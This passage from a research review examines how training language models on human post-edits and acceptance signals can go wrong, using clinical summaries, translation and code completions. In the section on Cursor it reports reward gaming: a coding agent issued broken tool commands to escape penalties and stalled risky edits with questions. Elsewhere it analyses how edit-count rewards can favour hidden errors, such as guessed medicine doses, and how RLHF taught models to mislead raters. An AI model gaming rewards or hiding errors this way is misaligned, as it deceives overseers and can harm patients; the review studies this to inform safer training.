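
The real notes are confidential, so the researchers built a partly artificial dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. The task was to summarise a patient's stay from earlier notes. Three small language models wrote drafts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited the medical content to match a clinician's summary of the same stay, and afterwards adjusted the layout and style to match. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and found all of them reasonable.

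These edits are heavier than most of the post-editing described so far. Drafts by Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, grew from an average of 107 words to 305. GPT-5.5 also edited without a deadline and always to match the clinician's summary, so the dataset is better for studying missing information than for studying effort or satisficing.

SFT on all the edits made the three models' summaries more like the clinicians' summaries but less faithful to the patients' notes. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 3.4 to 1.9 for Qwen, from 2.9 to 2.0 for Llama and from 2.3 to 2.1 for Gemma. Training on the clinicians' original summaries also made all three models less faithful. The cause is therefore the difference in information between the clinicians and the models, whether the clinicians edited a draft or wrote from scratch.

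Jeong and colleagues tested only SFT. DPO would probably have a similar problem, because it learns from the differences between the preferred and rejected texts, and the added fact appears only in the preferred one.

### Reverting the edits a model can't learn from

Jeong and colleagues undo individual ungrounded edits, because discarding the whole note would waste its other corrections. GPT-5.5 compares the draft, the post-edit and the earlier notes, lists the atomic edits and classifies them. It then reverses the unsuitable edits by removing additions, restoring deleted text and changing replacements back to the draft's wording. It also repairs any sentences that this breaks, though a version without these repairs worked about as well.

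The researchers trained Qwen on versions of the data in which they had reverted different shares of the ungrounded edits. The overlap column measures how well the medical terms match those in the clinician's summary. The next column measures how well the patient's notes support the claims, with a maximum of 1.

| Training data | Overlap with clinician's summary | Claims supported by notes | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
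|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.948 | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 0.874 | 1.9 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits reverted | 0.382 | 0.877 | 2.2 |
| 50% reverted | 0.372 | 0.905 | 2.4 |
| 75% reverted | 0.376 | 0.927 | 2.7 |
| 100% reverted | 0.371 | 0.953 | 3.3 |

Reverting the ungrounded edits restored nearly all the lost accuracy and hardly reduced the overlap with the clinicians' summaries. The steady improvement down the table suggests that a filter can help even if it misses some ungrounded edits.

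Nurse practitioners then compared the trained models' summaries of ten hospital stays with those of the untrained models. Models trained on all the edits wrote summaries that were less faithful to the notes in eight of the ten cases. Models trained without the ungrounded edits wrote summaries that were less faithful in one case, equally faithful in six and more faithful in three.

The filter depends on classifying edits correctly. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians in 75 to 80 per cent of cases on whether the notes supported an edit. On whether an edit was global or personal, it agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits, or 52 per cent. Random guessing would have done about as well, because the sample contained almost equal numbers of edits that GPT-5.5 had labelled global and personal. The experts also found the question hard and were unanimous on only 16 of the 25 edits.

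Learning preferences requires knowing which edits are personal, because a developer would remove those edits when building a model for all doctors but keep them when building one for a particular doctor. This classifier is not reliable enough for either purpose. Reverting the edits it classified as personal, in addition to the ungrounded ones, made Qwen and Llama more faithful to the notes. But the models gained less overlap with the clinicians' summaries, so some of the reverted edits were probably useful to everyone. In the nurse practitioners' comparison, the model trained this way was better than the untrained model in five cases and worse in four.

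GPT-5.5 both made the edits and classified them, which may have made classification easier. When Jeong and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to classify and revert the edits instead, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.9, compared with 3.3 with GPT-5.5. The filter still helped, but it may work less well on edits by real doctors, whose reasons are harder to guess.

In some cases, developers can give the model the missing information instead of reverting the edit. In the appliance manual, the editor may have written "turn off" because the manufacturer's word list requires it. A model that has the list in its input can learn to follow it, even when the list changes, rather than learning only that "turn off" is popular. Dhaipule and colleagues included the style guide and the relevant terms in the input for each training example. Adding information to the input doesn't help when the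 edit depends on a test result that didn't exist when the model wrote its draft.

### How missed errors enter training

Editors also leave errors in the text, and training treats the result as the preferred version. In this invented example, the editor corrects one error and misses two:

| | |
|---|---|
| Source | Reinigen Sie den Filter wöchentlich mit kaltem Wasser und lassen Sie ihn zwei Stunden trocknen. |
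| Draft | Clean the filter monthly with hot water and let it dry for two days. |
| Post-edit | Clean the filter monthly with cold water and let it dry for two days. |

The German text asks for weekly cleaning and two hours of drying. The editor changed "hot" to "cold" but overlooked "monthly" and "days".

SFT makes "monthly" and "days" more probable, just as it does "cold". It may even teach a newer model an error that it would not have made. A newer model that would have written "weekly" initially gives the post-edit's "monthly" a low probability, and SFT makes its largest updates where the training text is improbable.

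DPO has almost no effect on the two missed errors, just as it teaches almost nothing about the clumsy phrase in the appliance manual. "Monthly" comes before the first change, so its effects in the two texts cancel exactly, while the effects of "days", which comes after the change, only nearly cancel. If training raised the log-probability of "days" by 0.30 in the post-edit and by 0.28 in the draft, the gap that DPO rewards would grow by only 0.02, whereas SFT would reward the full 0.30. This small remainder doesn't depend on whether "days" is right.

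Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive this cancellation in *TAB-PO* for a different task, extracting facts from a text and recording them in a fixed format. They regard it as a weakness of DPO because their preferred texts are correct records and their rejected texts differ by a single mistake, so the shared words are right and the model ought to learn them. They add a term that works like SFT on any word of the preferred text to which the model assigns too low a probability.

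With post-edits, the cancellation offers some protection because the shared words may be wrong. Adding such a term could do harm by pushing a newer model towards errors that the editor missed. For example, if the model gives "monthly" a low probability because the source word is *wöchentlich* ("weekly"), the term would raise that probability. Developers often add an ordinary SFT loss to DPO to keep the preferred text from losing probability, but this also trains the model on the missed errors.

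Some other improvements to DPO could also stop the reward and penalty for an uncorrected error from cancelling. *GAW-PO* (2026) notes that DPO raises the probability of content in the preferred text while lowering the probability of the same content in the rejected text. It scores each word of the rejected text by how closely the word's effect on the model's parameters matches the effect of the preferred texts. If a method of this kind lowers the penalty on "monthly" in the draft but leaves the reward for "monthly" in the post-edit unchanged, the reward outweighs the penalty and the model learns the error.

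No experiment seems to have measured how many of the errors missed by editors a trained model repeats, so the size of the problem is unknown. It could be large, because the editors in the studies described earlier missed between 4 and 46 per cent of the errors they should have corrected.

More data can reduce the problem if different editors miss different errors. Suppose 30 per cent of editors leave "monthly" in similar sentences and the other 70 per cent write "weekly". After enough SFT, a model that always chooses the most probable word will write "weekly". But some mistakes have many possible corrections, as in the Finnish sentence that five students corrected in five ways. If the 70 per cent were split equally among five corrections, each would have only 14 per cent, and the model would still choose the original error.

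DPO makes better use of the same edits. Every editor who corrects the error provides a pair that lowers its probability, whichever correction they choose, while edits that miss the error barely affect its probability. A minority of attentive editors could therefore be enough, provided that few others introduce the same error. If a draft reads so well that every editor misses the error, a model can't learn to avoid it from their edits with either method.

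## Is a draft that needs fewer edits a better draft?

SFT and DPO learn from the words an editor changed. Some systems use a simpler signal, the amount of change, and treat a draft as better the less the user edits it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, made this the explicit goal of a writing assistant. In each round $t$ the assistant writes a draft $y_t$ and the user turns it into $y'_t$. Over $T$ rounds, the assistant should keep the total edit cost as low as possible:

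$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited text. It is zero for an unedited draft.

### Learning a written description of the user's taste

Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, changes only the prompt, not the language model. After the user edits a summary, the model compares the two versions and writes a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". When a new request arrives, CIPHER looks up the most similar earlier requests (one or five, depending on the version), has the model merge the preferences stored with them, and adds the result to the prompt. Users can read and correct this description.

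GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user in the tests. The assistant summarised documents from five sources and wrote emails from four kinds of notes, with 200 requests for each task. Every source had its own hidden list of preferences. For example, the simulated user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews. This user first judged whether a draft satisfied the list and edited it only if it didn't. Gao and colleagues added this step because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, including those that satisfied the list.

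Dividing the published totals by 200 gives the average number of token edits per draft:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt (best version) | 193 | 155 |
| CIPHER (best version) | 165 | 42 |
| True preferences in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced the editing of summaries by nearly a third and the editing of emails by 73 per cent. Three people also edited drafts written by CIPHER and drafts written with the true preferences. They left 60 per cent of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77 per cent of the others. However, the researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so they weren't editing to their own taste.

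### The case for counting edits

Users edit drafts because they need the text, unlike annotators, who are paid to compare texts. Collecting these edits costs the developer almost nothing, and they come from people doing real work, who are hard to simulate. Needing fewer edits is also useful in itself. Mistakes in drafts can take up doctors' time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors.

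The amount of editing a draft needs is a noisy guide to whether the assistant has understood the user. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave assistants different parts of Gao and colleagues' preference lists and had a simulated user edit their drafts. The correlation between edit distance and the accuracy of the assistant's preferences was only −0.43. Two drafts written from identical preferences could need very different amounts of editing.

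They also object that the simulated user, who judges each draft yes or no, may accept one that meets 65 per cent of the preferences as readily as one that meets them all. An unedited draft then gives the assistant no signal to improve. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER also stores the preference it used as the right one for that request. A user in a hurry could therefore confirm a wrong guess, which CIPHER would apply to similar requests.

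Other users leave a draft unedited because they trust the assistant and barely read the text. Gao and colleagues' experiment couldn't show how many errors such users miss, because their simulated user checked drafts only for style preferences.

### Errors that doctors left in

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patient messages. Four drafts each contained a serious error: a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, overlooked signs of a blood clot, and a child's dangerous diabetes complication mistaken for a stomach bug.

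PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed the errors in two thirds of four faulty drafts, on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

That is at most nine doctors per message, so at least four others edited each faulty reply but left the error in. Their edits would have raised the edit cost for reasons unrelated to the patient's safety.

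Trust probably contributed. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and the researchers suggest that seeing so many sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. The experiment had no group writing replies without a draft, so we can't tell how many of these errors the drafts caused. The doctors may also have been less careful than they would be with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials, doctors made little use of the drafting tools, and nearly all drafts needed editing before doctors sent them. Even if the drafts they used had needed few edits, we would learn little about the many they ignored.

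### What happens to accepted code

Programmers can accept a suggestion with one key press, and often do so only to try it. In Liang and colleagues' data, developers abandoned 31 per cent of accepted completions within 15 minutes, and 21 per cent of first edits removed the completion altogether. The suggestions came from models from 2024 and early 2025.

A stricter test is whether code reaches a commit, a version that the developer saves to the project's history. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, AI programs that can edit files and run commands by themselves. Only 59.4 per cent of the code the agents wrote reached a commit, and developers deleted most of the rest.

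Retention was higher in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the committed code:

| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's code that reached a commit | New security flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and agent together | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Almost entirely the agent | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Judged by retention alone, the agents did better work in vibe coding, but an automatic scanner found that the commits introduced about three times as many flaws per line. Baumann and colleagues say that retention may have been higher because the code suited the task better or because developers checked it less. Developers weren't passive, though, and objected to the agent's work after about 46 per cent of prompts in either mode. The projects and tasks may also have differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that careless checking let the flaws through.

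Developers also rewrite code after committing it. Participants in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) eventually changed 74 per cent of the generated code they had committed, after an average of 15 days. But developers constantly change code that people wrote, too. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that developers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code in the same projects. About a third of the commits that changed either kind were corrections. A later rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the original was bad, unless someone records the reason for it.

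### Acceptance as a reward

GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, originally tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards, wrote overlong completions padded with comments, and GitHub began to penalise unnecessary comments. The reward was meant to capture quality, relevance and helpfulness, so the measure of retained characters may not have caused the padding.

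GitHub trains a separate model to predict a programmer's next edit, using another language model as the grader. It decides which versions to release based on how often users accept the suggestions and how often they hide them.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains directly on acceptance. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

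$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25 per cent. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). Users benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, but they didn't receive noticeably more good ones.

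Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. They also describe two ways in which the model gamed the reward:

- Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty.
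- Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Left alone, this would have made edits much rarer.

Cursor fixed the first by counting broken commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that edits had fallen. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to fool them "essentially becomes a bug report". This is fair for failures that users or engineers notice, but an error that nobody notices produces no report, so the code stays in place and counts as a success.

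### Why hidden errors can be cheap

Favoring drafts that need fewer edits can reward such errors. Suppose a program drafts replies to patients who ask about their medicine, but its input doesn't include the current dose. It can leave a blank for the doctor to fill in, or guess and be wrong one time in five. Filling in the blank and correcting a wrong number each take one edit, so guessing needs fewer edits on average.

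| | Edits per message | Messages sent with a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a blank | 1 | 0% |
| Guess, and doctors notice every wrong dose | 0.20 | 0% |
| Guess, and doctors notice a third of wrong doses | 0.07 | 13% |

Guessing the dose reduces editing whether or not doctors notice every error. If they notice every wrong dose, guessing saves typing and harms no patients. If they notice only a third, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, 13 per cent of messages go out with a wrong dose, and editing falls further because doctors correct fewer errors.

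An error that users notice with probability $p$ and repair with $e$ edits adds $p \times e$ to the average edit cost. A clumsy sentence that 90 per cent of doctors would rewrite, at ten edits each, adds 9. A wrong dose that a third of them would notice and fix with one edit adds 0.33. Training could remove one clumsy sentence, introduce 26 wrong doses and still lower the edit cost, because the edit cost doesn't measure harm to patients.

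Training a model to need less editing won't necessarily increase hidden errors. A more capable model may write fewer clumsy sentences and fewer wrong doses, which would reduce both. The danger is greatest where the model can hide a problem more easily than solve it, for example by guessing instead of leaving a blank, or by leaving out a warning that the doctor would have had to reword.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to need fewer edits and then counted the errors its users missed. The closest evidence comes from training on human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), such training raised people's approval of a model's programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely made the programs more correct. The share of programs that people misjudged rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. On questions about a text, the share of answers they misjudged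 rose from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent with one reward and from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent with another. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for this. If people see only part of what happened, training on their judgements favours whatever looks best to them. Edits also depend on what people notice, so training a model to reduce them would probably have the same effect, but its size is unknown.

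### When fewer edits are good evidence

Edit cost is most reliable for qualities a user can see at a glance, such as bullet points, length or tone. Gao and colleagues mostly tested preferences of this kind. People can also be good at catching factual errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But it warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

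It also matters whether the editor has to answer for the result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75 per cent of developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56 per cent said they often had to make major changes. If those reports are accurate, a line they left alone is better evidence of a good draft than one that a hurried user accepted. But accountability isn't enough, since doctors are responsible for the messages they send and may still overlook a missing warning.

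To find errors that even careful editors miss, developers need evidence from after the edit, such as failed tests, security scans or a patient's later treatment. How long text or code stays unchanged is a weaker check, because a hidden error can remain as long as nobody looks at it again. In the experiment on human ratings, a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

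## How can edits be collected so that their reasons can be told apart?

When a later failure shows that an editor missed something, it's usually too late to find out whether the editor was hurried, satisfied or distracted. A developer can learn more while collecting the edits by recording each one more fully and by varying the task so that error correction, preference and satisficing lead to different results. The case for most of these steps rests on studies of how people edit, and only a few have been tried in training a model.

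### What to record with each pair

Each example in *LangMark* contains only a source, a draft and a post-edit. A fuller record would add who the editor was, what the instructions were, how the client paid, and a log of times and keystrokes. For their QE4PE experiment, Sarti and colleagues built a tool that logs when an editor opens and finishes a document, enters and leaves each segment, and presses each key.

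Instructions can determine how much people edit. *Beemo* (2024), a collection of language-model answers edited by experts, recommended changing between 20 and 40 per cent of each answer. Editors could skip answers that needed no edits or too many. The size of an edit in such a collection is therefore poor evidence of how bad the draft was. The skipped answers are worth keeping, along with the reason for skipping them, because marking an answer "needs no edits" is a clearer judgement than leaving a draft unedited in an ordinary log.

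Editing time is an unreliable measure of how strongly an editor prefers a change. Suppose three editors each spend two minutes changing "switch it off" to "turn it off". One is searching the manufacturer's word list, one can't decide between the verbs, and one is answering a text message. If developers weighted edits by time in training, so that a two-minute edit counted for more than a ten-second one, all three edits would get the same weight, although the undecided editor has almost no preference.

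*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) draws on psychological research showing that people usually make simple choices faster when they strongly prefer one option. Giving more weight to slow edits would assume the opposite, that more time means a stronger preference. But the rule for simple choices doesn't apply to edits either, because an editor who cares a lot about a sentence may spend a long time rewriting it.

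Editing time also depends heavily on the person and the text. Sarti and colleagues' statistical model explained 93 per cent of the variation in editing times when it included the identities of the translator and the segment, and 41 per cent when it didn't. They removed pauses of more than five minutes but counted shorter interruptions as editing.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used response times to train a reward model on comparisons between language models' answers. They trained the model to predict a wider gap in quality where an annotator had chosen faster. Because some annotators work faster than others, they compared times only within each annotator's own choices. The method worked on simulated data but performed poorly on real judgements from 227 crowdworkers. Those workers also had to explain their choices, which may have obscured the link between time and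 preference.

Time is still worth recording. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets don't include it, although logging it takes very little extra equipment. For edits, its safest use is to find drafts approved too quickly for anyone to have checked them, such as a 40-word sentence approved in two seconds. It can also show whether different deadlines in an experiment changed how long people worked.

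### Several editors and several drafts

If only one person edits a draft, the edits mix their taste with corrections that anyone would make. Álvarez-Vidal, Oliver and Badia (2021), in *What Do Post-Editors Correct?*, had two professional translators correct each of two Spanish drafts of a medical text, and found that their corrections differed greatly. When two editors disagree, a developer can't tell which one is unusual.

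Two editors can also agree by chance. If 30 per cent of editors would make an optional change, two editors will both make it 9 per cent of the time, and five will all make it only 0.2 per cent of the time. Comparing several people's edits can therefore separate shared changes from personal ones. But a shared change does not always correct an error, since nearly all of the Finnish students deleted pronouns that were grammatically correct. Someone still has to check the source to find out which shared changes were necessary.

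Agreement between annotators has helped in training reward models, though the annotators compared texts instead of editing them. Kaufmann and colleagues treated agreement among four annotators as the sign of a strong preference, and their reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on a separate test than one trained on the choices alone. It needed about 30 per cent fewer pairs to match that model. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Training on edits could similarly give more weight to changes that several editors made independently, but this seems to be untested.

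To measure anchoring, different editors need different drafts of the same source, assigned at random. This also produces the reverse edits that an ordinary log lacks. Suppose 20 editors receive "switch it off" and another 20 receive "turn it off":

| "Switch" changed to "turn" | "Turn" changed to "switch" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Most editors prefer "turn" |
| 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Some editors prefer each verb |
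| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Nobody's preference is strong enough to be worth an edit |

The final texts show how strong the anchor is. In the top row, 60 per cent of the editors who started from "switch" ended up with "turn", compared with 95 per cent of those who started from "turn", a difference of 35 percentage points due to the draft. In the bottom row the difference is 100 points. Every editor there kept the word in the draft, so an ordinary log from either group would have made them all seem satisfied with it.

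Everyone should receive the same information about where the drafts came from. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people who write audio descriptions of videos, cites earlier work in which experts edited a draft differently depending on whether they believed an AI had written it. Random drafts are a well-established way to study anchoring, but no published experiment seems to have used the results to correct a model's training.

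### Varying the time and the pay

If editors make a change when they have three minutes but not when they have twenty seconds, they probably wanted it in both cases. Comparing edits made under different time limits can therefore reveal preferences that the effort of editing would otherwise hide. The developer should assign the limits at random, since otherwise the harder drafts may get the longer limits. Each editor should also work under every limit, so that a slow typist isn't mistaken for someone with few preferences.

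Two time limits may be too few to show how time pressure affects editing. *Time pressure in translation* describes an experiment in which translators' arousal, measured by skin conductance and heart rate variability, rose and then fell as the time limit became stricter. Arousal isn't the same as willingness to edit, but the result is a reason not to assume that each cut in time has the same effect. One condition should offer ample time and hourly pay, so that editors have as little reason as possible to save effort.

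Pay could vary in the same way. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) paid authors who edited scientific abstracts a guaranteed $15, plus up to $16.50 depending on their performance, to encourage careful work. Offering such a bonus to a random half of the editors would show which edits people make only when they are paid for quality. The bonus should depend on readers' judgements, because paying by the number of changes would encourage editors to make more of them. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) is a model for this design. It randomly assigned 200 story writers and 400 writers of product pitches to four conditions and saved their text every five seconds.

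These steps follow from the evidence on effort, and nobody seems to have tested them in training.

### A blind choice afterwards

Some weeks later, the developer can show the editor three versions of the text in random order and without labels: the draft, the post-edit and a full rewrite by someone else. The source should appear next to them, so that the editor doesn't choose a mistranslation because it reads well. If the editor prefers the post-edit to the draft, that supports the weak claim that the edit was an improvement. A preference for the rewrite over the post-edit counts against the strong claim that the post-edit was what the editor wanted most.

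Editors choosing between a draft and their edited version may recognise their own wording and favour it. Other people don't have this bias, but their tastes differ from the editor's. Their choices are therefore better evidence that an edit helps readers in general, while the editor's choice is better evidence of a personal preference.

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers ranked a language model's paragraph alongside a professional writer's edit of it and two edits by a language model. The professional's edit came first 65 per cent of the time, and the unedited paragraph came last 60 per cent of the time. Human editing usually helped, but another version came first in about a third of the rankings, so automatically labelling the human edit as preferred would sometimes have been wrong.

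When people hardly edit, it also helps to ask them afterwards which text they prefer. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited an AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. They then chose between that paragraph and one they had written themselves, or said they liked both equally. Their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected, so the edits alone would have revealed little about which text they preferred.

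Training on people's choices is standard practice, but no one seems to have tested whether edit pairs train a better model when people later choose between the draft and the edit. The closest evidence is Huang and Goyal's experiment with separately written answers, where judging each pair individually worked much better than always preferring answers from the same source.

### Asking for the reason

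Editors can also choose a reason for each edit from a short menu, such as "wrong", "client's rule", "my taste" or "new information". This interrupts their work, but labelling the edits afterwards also takes time. Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to classify 25 edits, with three people judging each edit. The 75 judgements took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each, and the judges still often disagreed about which edits were personal.

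Existing datasets that label the reasons for edits are of limited use for studying corrections to machine drafts. The survey *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) finds that they come mainly from Wikipedia, academic writing and student essays, where people mostly revise human-written text. *ScholaWrite* (2025) also includes process data. It records ten graduate students writing research papers and links every keystroke to a labelled intention, such as improving fluency.

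There is some evidence that sorting edits by reason helps training. Jeong and colleagues' filter, which reverts edits that the model's input doesn't support, made models more accurate, although the edits were simulated. Dhaipule and colleagues used a language model, Kimi K2.5, to select Hindi post-edits that modernised the style or tidied the punctuation. They had no labelled examples to check the selection against and didn't train on unselected Hindi edits for comparison, so we don't know whether the selection helped. In both cases, a program assigned the reasons afterwards. Editors' own reasons might be more accurate, but they would have to be checked against what the editors do, just as the QE4PE translators' answers about highlights had to be.

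### Marking errors instead of correcting them

People can instead mark the wrong words without correcting them, which takes less effort. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, compared marking with correcting and trained a model on the data from each. Ten native German speakers, most of them translation students, worked on machine translations of English TED talks. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked errors in another 100, and chose which method to use for each of 100 more.

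The researchers then trained the original translation system on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. They used supervised fine-tuning for the corrections, and for the markings they trained it to make unmarked words more probable and marked words less probable, with equal weight on each.

| | Corrections | Markings |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Sentences left untouched | 0.3% | 26.2% |
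| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Agreement of people with themselves (alpha) | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| BLEU after training (23.9 before) | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| METEOR after training (42.7 before) | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| New translation at least as good as the old one, judged by people | 65.2% | 64.0% |

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, yet the systems trained on each kind of feedback were almost equally good. When Kreutzer and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the corrections, to match the time spent on markings, the system scored 24.1 on BLEU and 44.2 on METEOR, another automatic score on which higher is better. For the same amount of work, markings therefore did better on BLEU and equally well on METEOR. Random markings also gave a BLEU of 24.1, lower than human markings did, so the human markings contained useful information.

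The gains were small for both methods. The automatic scores compared the output with independent translations, which may have penalised the system trained on corrections for learning the editors' optional changes. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that markings need "several orders of magnitude" less effort than corrections, but their own figures show that markings took a fifth of the time and a twentieth of the clicks and keystrokes.

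People left 273 sentences alone when marking but only three when correcting, which suggests that many of the corrections were optional. But part of the difference arises because markings can't show that a word is missing or that the word order is wrong. People also disagreed more about what to mark than about what to correct.

An editor could combine the two methods by first marking wrong words in one colour and words that could be better in another, before changing anything. In the appliance manual, the editor would mark "eventually gets" as wrong, and "switch" and "for the duration of" as improvable, then change the first two and leave the third. A passage that the editor marked but didn't change would be direct evidence of satisficing, which a log of edits alone can't provide. This combination is untested, and marking a problem might encourage people to fix it.

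Markings may be even more useful with language models, which can try to write the correction. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) found that a model tended to treat its own translations as correct and leave them unchanged. With human markings, it edited the marked words twice as often, and nearly 70 per cent of those edits were correct.

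### Public data that already exist

Researchers can try parts of this design on existing data. The largest public source is the Translation Process Research Database of CRITT, a translation research centre. *The CRITT Translation Process Research Database* describes almost 30 studies in which more than 300 translators translated, post-edited, revised, wrote or copied texts. According to CRITT's *TPR DB* page, the recordings include keystrokes and eye movements. CRITT's *public studies* page explains how to download the raw logs and summary tables.

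Eye movements could help explain why an editor left a passage unchanged. If the editor never looked directly at an uncorrected error, they probably overlooked it. If they looked back and forth between the error and the source, they may have considered a change and decided against it, or failed to see what was wrong.

*DivEMT* is better suited to measuring anchoring. It contains 112 short English documents translated into six languages. For each language, three professionals took turns so that every document has one translation from scratch and one post-edit of each of two systems' drafts. Researchers could test whether each post-edit stays closer to its own draft than to the other draft, and how far both post-edits are from the unaided translation. Only one person edited each draft in each language, so differences in personal taste average out only over many documents. The original researchers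 didn't assess the quality of the final texts, which would be necessary to judge whether anchoring harmed them.

QE4PE has the most editors per draft. For both Italian and Dutch, 12 translators edited the same 413 segments with full logging, and three more edited them without it. Other translators then rated the drafts and all 12 logged post-edits for 148 of the segments. Researchers could use these ratings to test whether changes that most editors made improved the text more than changes that only one editor made. Sarti and colleagues found that whether a segment stayed unedited depended strongly on the translator. Researchers could also use the planted errors to check whether editors who missed them had spent less time on the segment.

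Most of the logged translators saw the highlights, which complicates such comparisons. Each source also had only one draft, so the data can't measure anchoring. Neither DivEMT nor QE4PE varied the deadline or the pay, so estimating the effect of effort would require a new experiment.

### An example with 100 drafts

A developer who wants to know why editors change or leave a certain kind of doubtful phrase could start such an experiment with 100 drafts that all contain it. Editors A and B would both work on all 100, with a limit of 20 seconds per draft for a random 50 and three minutes per draft for the other 50.

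A month later, both editors see three unlabelled versions of each of the 50 texts with the short limit. These are the draft, A's post-edit and a full rewrite by a third translator. (If A changed nothing, the draft appears only once and a vote for it counts as a vote for the draft.) These invented results show what each reading would predict:

| | Error correction | A's preference | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
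| Phrases A changed in 20 seconds | 46 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Phrases A changed in three minutes | 48 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Phrases B changed in 20 seconds | 45 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Phrases B changed in three minutes | 47 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| A later chooses draft / post-edit / rewrite | 1 / 26 / 23 | 6 / 35 / 9 | 7 / 5 / 38 |
| B later chooses draft / post-edit / rewrite | 2 / 24 / 24 | 20 / 13 / 17 | 8 / 6 / 36 |

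If the phrase is an error, both editors change it even when short of time, and both later reject the draft. They choose the post-edit about as often as the rewrite, so the quick correction was good enough. A check against the source would confirm the error, since the editors could also agree because they share a taste.

If the edits reflect A's taste, A will change the phrase under either limit, and B rarely will. When they later choose between wordings without knowing whose is whose, A will pick the same wording again, and B will have no clear favourite.

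If the editors are satisficing, both make few changes in 20 seconds and many in three minutes. Later, they choose the rewrite over the drafts A left unedited, so leaving those drafts alone did not mean A approved of them.

Editors who overlook the phrase when they are rushed would produce the same pattern as editors who notice it and move on. Having editors mark the draft before they edit it could separate the two, and so could planting a few errors. If the editors also missed obvious planted errors within 20 seconds, they were probably not reading carefully enough to notice the phrase.

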